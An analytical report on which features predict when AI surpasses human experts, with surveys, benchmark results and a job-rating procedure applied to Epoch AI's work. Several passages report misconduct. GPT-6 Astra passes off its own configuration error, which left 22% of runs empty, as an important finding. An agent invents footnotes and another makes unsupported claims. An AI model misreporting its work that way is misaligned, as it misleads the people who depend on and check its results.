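| Market making | 2010 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Weak? |
| Limit hold'em | 2015 | No | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | No | Strong |
| Go | 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Strong |
| No-limit hold'em | 2017 | No | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | No | Strong |
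| Protein structures | 2020 | Yes? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Weak |
| ImageNet photographs | After 2020 | Yes? | No | Yes | Yes? | No | Yes | Weak |
| Stratego | 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Strong |
| Hurricane tracks | 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No? | Yes | Strong |
| Open conjectures | 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Table tennis | None | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? | No | Strong |
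| Bridge, full game | None | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Strong |
| Dota 2, full game | None | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Strong |
| Picking investments | None | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Weak |
| Benefit of a drug | None | No | No? | Yes | No | No | No | Weak |
| Public events | None | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Weak |

The evidence on bridge dates from 2022, so a machine may have passed the best players since then.

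### Comparing the cases in pairs

A simple way to score a feature is to take every pair of cases in which one has the feature and the other lacks it, and count how often the case with the feature came first. If that happened in $E$ pairs and the reverse in $L$ pairs, the score is

$$\frac{E}{E+L}$$

A score of 0.5 means the feature gives no information, and 1 means the case with the feature always came first. A case without a date counts as later than any case with one. The score excludes pairs whose order is unknown: pairs with the same year, pairs with no date on either side, and pairs that compare the photographs with a case from 2025 or 2026.

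Seven cases have perfect information and 11 lack it, which makes 77 pairs with one case from each group. AI surpassed experts at Go, for example, later than at market making and limit hold'em, in the same year as at no-limit hold'em, and earlier than in the other eight cases that lack perfect information.

| Case with perfect information | Came first | Came later | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 11 | 0 | 0 |
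| Backgammon | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Go | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Protein structures | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| ImageNet photographs | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Open conjectures | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 61 | 12 | 4 |

The score is $61/73 = 0.84$. Counting proteins and photographs as lacking perfect information raises it to 0.89.

The second feature is *cheap, scored practice*, which combines two of the original five. A case has it if a program can make many attempts at little cost and get a reliable score for each soon afterwards. All ten cases with a simulator qualify. Market making does too, because a firm can make thousands of small real trades a day and see the result of each. Eleven cases therefore have the feature and seven don't, which by coincidence gives 77 pairs again.

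| Cases with cheap, scored practice | Came first | Came later | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cases dated 1997 to 2017 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Stratego | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Open conjectures | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Bridge | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Dota 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 58 | 8 | 11 |

This score is $58/66 = 0.88$. It falls to 0.71 if market making is classed as lacking cheap practice and table tennis as having it, because of Sony AI's simulator.

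The same calculation for every column gives the scores below. The last column leaves out the six cases without a date.

| Feature | Cases with it | Cases without it | Score, all 18 | Score, 12 dated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 7 | 11 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Fixed rules | 15 | 3 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Stationarity | 14 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Fast feedback | 13 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Simulator | 10 | 8 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
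| Cheap, scored practice | 11 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Labelled archive | 7 | 11 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Weak experts | 6 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Perfect information looks much less useful without the undated cases. All six lack it, but they also lack other features, so they can't show that hidden information held machines back. In the last column, the perfect score for fixed rules comes from a single case, the photographs, and the low score for stationarity comes from market making alone. Fast feedback and cheap practice hold up best.

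The score for weak experts is surprisingly low, since weak experts should be easier to beat. One reason is that fields with poor feedback for people often have poor feedback for machines too. Another is that a machine must beat the best specialists, and nobody can identify them in a field like investing. If a machine only had to beat the typical professional, index funds would count as having surpassed fund managers before 1997, and that change alone would raise the score from 0.30 to 0.48.

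### Why a significance test would mislead

A significance test estimates how often luck alone would produce a score this high, assuming the cases are independent, but many of these are closely related. The best programs for checkers and chess both used alpha-beta search, regret minimisation produced strong play in both forms of hold'em, and DeepMind built the programs for Go, proteins and hurricane tracks. The 77 pairs also come from only 18 cases, so one wrong date for a game with perfect information can change as many as 11 pairs.

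Suppose the 18 cases carry about as much information as six independent ones, three with a feature and three without. There are 20 ways to choose which three come first, so the three with the feature would all come first by luck 5% of the time. With eight features to test, the chance that at least one would do this by luck is about a third, if the tests are independent. Anyone who codes these cases today also knows how they turned out, which could easily influence how they code the doubtful ones.

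A more modest check removes the most closely related cases. Without checkers, backgammon, chess and Go, the score for perfect information drops from 0.84 to 0.67, and the score for cheap practice drops from 0.88 to 0.79. The score for cheap practice therefore depends less on board games.

### Research effort

All of this assumes that the features affected the dates. Researchers may simply have worked harder on some domains than on others.

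Allis blamed a lack of effort for Chinese chess lagging behind chess, and in 1994 he correctly expected it to stay several years behind. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and the Inspur computer beat the Chinese grandmasters in 2006, according to China Daily's *Computers remain undefeated on chess board for 20 years* (2017). *Chinese Chess Information*, a page from about 2008 by the International Computer Games Association, predicted that the strongest program would beat the top human around 2010, four years after the defensible date for chess, 2006.

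The larger size of Chinese chess might explain the lag just as well. An average position offers about 38 legal moves, against 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 95 moves instead of 80. Looking $D$ moves ahead with ideal alpha-beta pruning takes about $b^{D/2}$ positions, where $b$ is the number of legal moves. To look 14 moves ahead, a Chinese chess program therefore needs

$$\left(\frac{38}{35}\right)^{7} \approx 1.8$$

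times as many positions as a chess program. But if what matters is looking ahead through the same *share* of the game, it has to see 16.6 moves ahead, and then it needs about 210 times as many.

Chess results offer a way to convert these figures into years. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that chess programs gained 242 rating points for every tenfold increase in computing power, and that ratings rose by about 38 points a year. If the same rates applied to Chinese chess, a factor of 1.8 would equal about 60 points, or less than two years of progress, and a factor of 210 would equal about 560 points, or 15 years. The actual lag was between four and nine years. Size could therefore explain all of the lag or very little of it, so Allis's explanation is possible but unproven.

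Allis's own thesis contains two cases that count against effort as a general explanation. Go programs still played like weak club players in 1994, although Mark Boon and Ken Chen, who wrote two of the best, were strong players themselves and sponsors offered large prizes. Scrabble programs played near the top human level after relatively little research. Effort seems to matter most once a method works. Allis thought researchers could already solve awari, the African sowing game, but expected it to take several more years only because nobody treated it as a priority. Dota 2 may have no date for surpassing experts partly because OpenAI retired its program after it beat the world champions at a reduced version of the game.

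### Computing power

Thompson and colleagues also measured how much of the improvement in several fields went along with more computing power.

| Field | Share of the variation in performance that computing power accounts for | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 73% to 94% | 18 to 22 |
| Protein structures | 87% | 5 |

These shares probably overstate the contribution of computing power. It grew steadily for decades, so anything else that grew over the same period, such as the number of researchers or their experience, would fit the data well too. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that such data would not normally establish a cause, and they rely instead on experiments by engineers. For example, engineers let a weather program run for two hours, when it will have only one in practice, to see whether a faster computer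 would improve the forecast. The protein figure is especially weak because only five entries from about 200 papers could be dated and matched with data on computing power.

Computing power also partly reflects effort. The same researchers roughly estimate that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. Better chips account for a factor of about 100, and the remaining factor of 75 came from using more processors, which takes money.

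The relationship between computing power and performance also depends on the method. The study cites evidence that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, years before Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer. The weather figures describe physics programs, the best of which GraphCast later beat with far less computing per forecast. A review on the blog srconstantin, covering progress up to about 2016, found that performance in strategy games had mostly followed the growth of hardware, while image and speech recognition had jumped when neural networks arrived.

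Computing power can explain why AI surpassed experts in one domain before another only if the two domains needed different amounts of it. Among board games, size is a fair guide to how much a game needed. It fails for limit hold'em, a small game that machines mastered late, and for Stratego, where Ataraxos succeeded with far less computing power than DeepNash had used. Outside games, the computer-vision researcher Alexei Efros recalls in SciLogs' *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore* that face recognition made its breakthrough in the late 1990s with relatively little processing power.

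### Prestige and the choice of what to measure

Ensmenger (2011) argues in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that chess received more attention than its technical merits justified. The title comes from the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who in 1965 defended his use of scarce computer time by comparing chess to the fruit fly in genetics. People had long treated skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence, and researchers could also use the game's technical literature, network of enthusiasts and regular competitions. Ensmenger argues that the success of chess drew attention away from other problems and from methods that might have taught researchers more.

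Prestige predicts the order poorly, though. Chess had the most prestige, but on the defensible dates, machines surpassed the best checkers, Othello and backgammon players first.

But attention makes the features harder to interpret. Claude Shannon, who wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, chose the game in 1950 partly because its moves and goal were sharply defined. Fixed rules therefore attracted researchers and also made the task easier, and the dates can't separate the two effects. Cases are also easier to date when performance is easy to measure. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, noted that tournament players had carried numerical ratings for 40 years and that the same ratings could track machines. Drug developers have no similar ratings. Some of the six undated cases may lack a date because the evidence is hard to collect, which would make features associated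 with good measurement look like better predictors than they are.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes a broader objection in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology. The paradox, from a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that tasks people find hard are easy for machines and the reverse. Narayanan points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring how bright a picture is, and rarely discuss tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs, because they make little headway on them. If there were 100 tasks, 25 of each kind, difficulty for people would not predict difficulty for machines. But if researchers discussed only the 50 tasks that are hard for one and easy for the other, the paradox would seem to hold without exception.

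A similar problem could distort any table of famous cases. The 18 cases are partly protected because they include some that are hard for both people and machines, such as picking investments, but they include none that are easy for both. Lists drawn up before the results came in are safer, and the 15 games for which Allis and his colleagues made forecasts in 1990 are one of the few good examples.

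Narayanan doubts that any simple rule predicts which abilities will come next, but he suggests that machines may be limited in a field like law because they lack a *verifier*, a way to get immediate and accurate feedback on millions of attempts. A verifier provides plentiful, scored practice, which is the best-supported feature, so his criticism of the paradox does not count against that feature.

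### Datasets or algorithms

In 2016, Alexander Wissner-Gross proposed a different explanation in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge. He listed six well-known breakthroughs and, for each, compared the age of the key algorithm with that of the key dataset.

| Breakthrough | Algorithm and its age | Dataset and its age |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts, 3 years |
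| Deep Blue, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, under a year |
| Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents, 1 year |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | Convolutional network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
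| Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | Arcade Learning Environment, 2 years |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three. Wissner-Gross inferred that a lack of good datasets might have been holding AI back, and that providing them could speed up progress considerably.

The comparison dates algorithms and datasets differently. The six algorithms are mostly "variants" of the ones whose ages appear in the table, so their age is counted from a much earlier algorithm and ignores later improvements. A dataset's age is counted from its latest version. Watson's documents came largely from Wikipedia, which was ten years old in 2011, but its dataset counts as one year old because it was updated in 2010. Dating both the same way would narrow the gap.

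The datasets were also chosen in hindsight, so the list leaves out those that led to no breakthrough. Share prices, for example, have been recorded for more than a century without producing a machine that can reliably pick investments. Google gathered its translation text in the same year as the breakthrough, presumably for that project, so the short gap shows only that the project moved quickly. *Datasets*, a chapter from a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes a dataset as part of how researchers define the problem they end up solving. If so, a breakthrough on ImageNet could hardly have come before the dataset existed.

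Several entries are questionable. The Arcade Learning Environment is a simulator with no labelled examples. Deep Blue relied mainly on search, and recorded games helped with its openings. Speech recognition did not reach human level on any ordinary test in 1994, since systems in 2016 still only roughly matched professional transcribers on one set of telephone calls.

AlphaFold 2 reverses the pattern. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971, 49 years before AlphaFold 2 succeeded, whereas the network relied heavily on attention, the central mechanism of the *transformer* design that Google researchers published in 2017. Wissner-Gross could reasonably reply that the archive became large enough only recently, but then the result depends on when a dataset counts as available.

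The list also leaves out computing power. Souza and colleagues argue that open labelled datasets became decisive only after computing power stopped being the main obstacle, in the early 2010s. On that account, neural networks needed both the datasets and graphics processors, and the ages of the algorithms mostly reflect how long it took for both to become available.

A newer version of the claim holds up better against these objections. In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, first published in 2025, Jack Morris argues that each of four recent breakthroughs gave AI a new source to learn from: ImageNet's labelled pictures, the text of the web, people's ratings of a model's answers, and verifiers such as calculators and compilers. A verifier is not a dataset, because it checks new answers and stores none. Morris's list therefore supports a broader claim that covers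 any readily available source of reliable correction. However, the list includes only successes, all from the line of work that led to today's language models.

### How the useful features changed

Morris's sources appeared one after another, which suggests that a feature's value depends on the method in use. Sorting the 18 cases by date shows how much the mix of features changed. Each entry is the number of cases in that period that had the feature.

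| Feature | 1997–2006 | 2010–2017 | 2020–2026 | No date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| Fixed rules | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| Stationarity | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 6 |
| Fast feedback | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 6 |
| Simulator | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Labelled archive | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

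In the first period search was the leading method, and it suited checkers and chess, which have fixed rules and perfect information. Backgammon was an early success for self-play, which depended most on having a simulator. By 2017 regret minimisation could handle hidden cards, so perfect information mattered less. Since 2020 most successes have come from learning on large archives, and two of the five came without fast feedback.

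The archive feature has a poor overall score of 0.37 because machines mastered the early games without an archive, so every later success with one counts against the feature when compared with those games. A forecaster who had scored the features in 2010 would have ranked archives near the bottom, just before they helped machines succeed with photographs and proteins. Computer vision was also a standard example of Moravec's paradox until neural networks began to succeed at it in about 2012.

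General-purpose models have changed the question again because they apply what they learned elsewhere to new tasks. Mathematicians had proof checkers for half a century before models could make good use of them on open conjectures. Forecasting public events has only fixed rules and an archive, yet bots have matched professional forecasters. A table of a domain's own features misses skills learned in other domains. For a forecast made in late 2026, the relevant question is therefore whether the task itself or a closely related one offers easily repeated, scored practice.

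## Forecasting open-ended work in changing conditions

AI researchers have published dated forecasts since 2016, and some can now be scored. Their errors are a useful guide to open-ended work, where nobody can write down in advance exactly what a good result looks like and conditions may change before the result is known.

### Scoring the researchers' forecasts

The 352 machine learning researchers surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gave their forecasts in May and June 2016. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about the same 32 tasks and seven new ones for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The table below covers ten tasks with reasonably clear outcomes. Each forecast is the year by which the researchers' combined estimates gave AI an even chance of success. The last column is the expected wait divided by the actual wait,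 so a figure above 1 means AI succeeded sooner than expected.

| Task | Forecast | What happened | Expected wait ÷ actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals in 2019 | 1.2 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | Not done; AlphaStar fell short in 2019 | Under 0.6 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | No robot known to do it | Under 0.6 |
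| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | No robot known to do it | Under 0.9 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex, 2021 | 1.6 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57, on 57 standard games, 2020 | 2.2 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | GPT-4, 2023 | 1.4 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2, 2025 | 3.8 |
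| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | OpenAI's models, 2026 | 4.3 |
| Solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones | 2050 | OpenAI's model, 2026 | 9 |

The last forecast comes from the 2023 survey and the others from 2016. The Putnam is a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, without the students' time limit. The best student scored 90.

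The forecast errors are partly related to the tasks' features. Seven of the ten tasks allow plentiful, scored practice, and AI succeeded earlier than forecast on six of them. The exception is StarCraft II, perhaps only because DeepMind stopped working on it. In the 2023 survey, a task counts as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, whether or not it wants to. Of the three tasks without such practice, the two for robots are overdue. The third, the essay, came early, presumably because models had a huge archive of writing to learn from.

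This is weak evidence. If the seven tasks that came early were a random draw from the ten, they would include at least six of the seven with scored practice 18% of the time. A cruder rule, that physical tasks take longer than researchers expect and all others take less time, fits nine of the ten.

The sizes of the errors are also misleading. By late 2026, enough time had passed to show that a forecast of 2022 was too early, but the only error that could be found in a forecast of 2050 was that it was too late. Some long forecasts from 2016 are still open, such as AI writing a best-selling novel by 2049 and robots working as surgeons by 2053, and any of these could prove too early.

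Still, the researchers were badly wrong about mathematics. In 2023 they expected one result to take 27 years, and it took three. They seem to have judged tasks by how hard they are for people. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name one of the last occupations that machines would take over, the most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs.

The survey's forecast about theorems covered both generating theorems and proving them. Models proved research-level theorems in 2026, but people had already posed most of them, so AI has probably not yet completed the full task.

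The wording of the questions affected the answers too. Some researchers gave a probability for each year on a list, while others gave a year for each probability. The first group gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 34 years, and the second group gave even odds within 17. The combined estimate was 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the estimate was 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap of about 70 years.

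### A procedure for rating a job

A forecaster can reduce this sensitivity to wording by making the parts of the job explicit. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the job into parts that one person could hand to another, and count the work of joining them as a part.
2. Rate each part on the features, above all on whether AI can practise it, or something close to it, many times with a reliable score.
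3. Where no such practice exists, ask whether somebody could build a checker or a simulator.
4. Compare how long it takes to collect results with how long the lessons from them stay true.
5. Measure how well people do each part, under the standard that their employer or client applies.
6. Give a range of dates for each part, and write down what evidence would change it.

Lists of tasks exist for some jobs. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes one for AI research, based on the US government's database of occupations, but notes that someone would still have to measure how well AI does each task. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* argues that real tasks come in bundles that are hard to separate, so a model might do every task well in isolation and still fail at the job because it lacks the context that connects them.

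The second step puts scored practice first because that feature held up best in the pairwise comparison of 18 cases. The third step needs care because a checker may measure the wrong thing. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's own tests but did far worse in hospitals.

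The fourth step is to compare the time $R$ it takes to collect enough results to learn from with the time $C$ that the patterns in those results last. When $R$ is much shorter than $C$, retraining keeps up with the changes, as it does in spam filtering and weather forecasting. When $R$ is longer than $C$, the patterns change before there are enough results to learn them. Picking investments is close to the second case, because it can take 16 years to confirm a good strategy and rivals may copy it within a few.

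The last step, combining forecasts for the parts of a job, is easy to get wrong because AI can take over the whole job only when it can do every part. Suppose a job has three parts, and AI has a 50% chance of mastering each by 2028. The chance that it can do the whole job by then is 12.5% if the parts are independent, and 50% if AI would master either all three or none. The true chance is probably in between, since the same models would do all three parts.

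### One researcher's job

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives a worked example. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to get AI agents to do three pieces of Epoch's work, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each.

The first task was to rebuild a web page that lets visitors experiment with an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code produced a working page, but it lacked some features and its predictions differed widely from the real model's. The second was to write an article from survey data that Ho supplied. Claude Opus 4.5 made unsupported claims, and about forty comments over two rounds did not fix the draft, so Ho judged it easier to start again. The third was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. ChatGPT's agent moved the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes.

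Ho gave even odds that AI would succeed at the web page by late 2027, at the copying by mid-2028 and at the article by about the end of 2028. He finds writing an article easier than building the web page, but expects AI to take longer to learn it, partly because laboratories can't easily measure good writing.

The table applies the procedure to Ho's three tasks and to a fourth task that is part of any researcher's job, choosing what to study. Each range is a judgement, made in December 2026, about where the middle half of the probability lies.

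| Part of the job | Scored practice | Possible checker | How long lessons last | Human baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the interactive web page | Plenty, in similar programming | Compare its output with the original model's | Years | Epoch's published page | 2027–2028 |
| Copy an article to two websites | Some, in general computer use | Compare the pages with the draft | Until a website changes its editor | About two hours of Ho's time | 2027–2030 |
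| Turn data into an article | Some for analysis, little for writing | Automatic for the figures, an editor for the rest | Months, because AI changes quickly | Ho's article after comments | 2027–2030 |
| Choose what to study next | None | None that is convincing | Months | Nobody has measured it | 2030 to after 2040 |

The range for copying an article rests on a rough calculation. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Ho took the best models' horizon as about five hours, and cited a finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for work done by looking at a screen and clicking. That gives a horizon $h$ of between 3 and 7.5 minutes. If horizons double twice a year, the number of years until they reach two hours is

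$$\frac{\log_2(120/h)}{2}$$

At two doublings a year, a model would take 2.7 years to go from 3 minutes to two hours, or 2 years from 7.5 minutes. A model should therefore reach two hours sometime in 2028, which agrees with Ho's forecast. At three doublings a year, it would get there in 2027.

However, a 50% success rate is too low for an article that goes to more than ten thousand subscribers. At one point the agent's cursor hovered over the button to publish the garbled version. Epoch AI estimates that requiring higher reliability can shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold. At two doublings a year, making up a factor of ten takes another 1.7 years, which pushes the date to about 2030.

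The forecast for choosing what to study has the widest range because the procedure has almost no evidence to use. A forecaster could give a model only research published before 2020 and check whether it picks the questions that later proved important. This test would mostly reward picking the questions researchers went on to study, since nobody knows what the neglected ones would have led to.

The whole job can't be automated before its last part, so its range is also 2030 to after 2040. This forecast should move earlier if a model picks better questions than Epoch's staff in a blind comparison, and later if models go a year without improving on the open-ended parts of Epoch's own tests.

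### Work measured in 2025 and 2026

The best test of the procedure is real work from the past two years. AI improved at some of this work much faster than we would expect from its features.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, best agent | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| OpenAI's research tasks, two to four hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
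| OpenAI's research tasks, four to eight hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Epoch AI's own work, best model | 65% (October 2026) | 82% (November 2026) |

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the first measure, which gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, each with a brief and files. People then judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In 2025, the most common fault was work below professional standard. Anthropic reported the 41.3% result for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

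The procedure would probably have missed this rise. A program can't judge most of these projects, so a forecaster who looked only for automatic checks would have expected slow progress. Much of the rise may be due to steady improvement on individual requirements, which can look like a sudden jump in completed projects. If a project has ten requirements and the client rejects it when any one fails, an agent that meets each requirement 69% of the time completes about 2.5% of projects, and one that meets each 91.5% of the time completes about 41%.

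The odds of success rose about 27-fold in 13 months, and at the same rate success would reach 90% around September 2027. This projection is risky because it rests on two results and the remaining projects may be the hardest.

Freelance projects are also a favourable sample. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes a test by Upwork, the freelance marketplace, on 322 fixed-price jobs with a clearly defined scope, which left out open-ended and complex work. Companies hire freelancers partly for work that they can describe in a brief, so tests built on freelance jobs are weaker evidence about the work that companies keep for their own staff.

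OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports measurements from the company's own researchers. A separate AI agent classified whether each task had succeeded. The analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably removed much of the open-ended work. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced.

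EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) covers the November update, which counts only tasks that agents completed without help. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise since March could come from better delegation, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

In the same update, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A forecaster relying on the verifier's law alone would have expected the reverse, because a programmer can test whether code gives the right answers and how fast it runs. The serving tasks may have been harder, or the code may have depended on details of OpenAI's systems that models rarely see in training.

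Epoch AI's hand-graded tests come closest to open-ended work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standards Epoch applies to people, on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work involving judgement.

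Judgement matters even in technical tasks. For example, in a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models.

The requirements AI meets may be the easiest ones, so a score of 65% does not mean that it is two thirds of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. But they had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try.

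*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported three weeks later that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. The choice of human baseline also mattered, because two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would have, but not as well as an employee.

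### Three views of open-ended work

Researchers disagree about what these results imply for work that AI now does badly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

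Epoch's results and METR's review of AI-written code are both evidence of a gap, but it is harder to say whether the gap is growing. A benchmark score can't rise above 100%, so a gap between two percentages tends to shrink once nearly all the checkable tasks are solved, even if AI is still advancing faster on harder checkable problems. The jump from olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis suggests that it is. But the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's scores also rose quickly, and nobody has measured both kinds of work on one scale for long enough to compare the rates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

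Kapoor and colleagues also expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has effects. This is separate from the claim about the chasm because it concerns how long employers take to use a capable machine, so it could be true even if AI surpassed every expert tomorrow.

Other researchers expect general-purpose models to transfer skills from checkable work to other work. Some evidence supports this. Bots caught up with professional forecasters within about a year, and models wrote correct proofs without a computer checking each step. Scores on the Remote Labor Index also rose, although nobody could have trained a model on an automatic score for most of its projects. But transfer is uneven. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are about equally good at benchmarks but 17 points apart on Epoch's work, and models that ranked high on a popular general test did not trade better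 than lower-ranked ones in *LiveTradeBench*.

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that the weaknesses of current models are a poor guide to those of future ones. The paper cites a 2013 study in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do best where people could specify a problem and measure success, because a programmer had to write the rules. Neural networks soon removed the need for hand-written rules, but measurable success still mattered because it makes reinforcement learning possible. Erdil also cites a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and could not do; the table includes neither programming nor mathematics.

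Erdil prefers to start from the human brain. By his estimate, AI developers already have as much computing power and, for most tasks, as much data as a person uses in a lifetime, so what they lack is an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one with at most about $10^{45}$ operations, and people have spent between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$ so far. If the amount still needed is equally likely to fall at any power of ten up to 45, and spending grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is

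$$\frac{3}{45-30} = 20\%$$

or 16% from the lower starting point. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions, and it gives no order for tasks on its own. For the order, Erdil expects AI to do best where it has more data than people and where evolution has not given people an especially good algorithm. That would put scientific reasoning before physical skill, which fits the errors in the 2016 survey.

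David Silver and Richard Sutton offer a third view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect the largest gains to come when AI agents learn from their own actions in the world over months or years, with rewards based on measured results instead of a person's opinion of the agent's answer. For example, a health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep.

Game-playing programs and racing drones show how well learning from experience works in a simulator. There is less evidence from outside simulators. Sony AI used data from real matches to improve its table tennis robot's simulator, and market-making programs learn from thousands of real trades a day, but both get a clear score within seconds. No comparable success is known in a job whose results take a year to appear.

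Running many copies of an agent might make up for slow feedback. If ten thousand copies each advised a different customer, they would produce ten thousand results after a single three-month wait. This works only if the results are reasonably independent. In a recession, most of the customers would do badly together, and the agent would learn much less than it would from ten thousand independent results.

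These views imply different dates for the same job. AI would surpass experts at choosing what to study near the start of the range if transfer is strong, and near the end or later if the chasm is growing. In Silver and Sutton's view, the date depends on whether laboratories let agents run long research programmes and learn from the results. The evidence so far favours transfer for work that comes with a brief and Kapoor and colleagues' view for work without one, though the evidence for their view comes from a few early tests.

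### Where the procedure goes wrong

Rating a job by its easiest part makes the forecast too early. Hinton made this mistake in his 2016 prediction about radiologists, because reading scans was only the part of the job that AI could learn from an archive. Ho warns against this mistake and points out that people often don't discover a bottleneck until they reach it. Epoch used to prepare its podcasts by thinking up questions in advance. If a model did that better, the hard part would become following what a guest says and asking the right question next, which is not on Ho's list of tasks.

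A forecast based on the part of a job that people find hardest can be too late, as it was for mathematics. Assessing each part separately helps avoid forecasts that are too late or too early, but only if the forecaster includes the parts that nobody thinks of as work. For example, GPT-6 Astra failed to notice that a result looked wrong in its pilot experiment, and a professional describing the job may not mention that skill.

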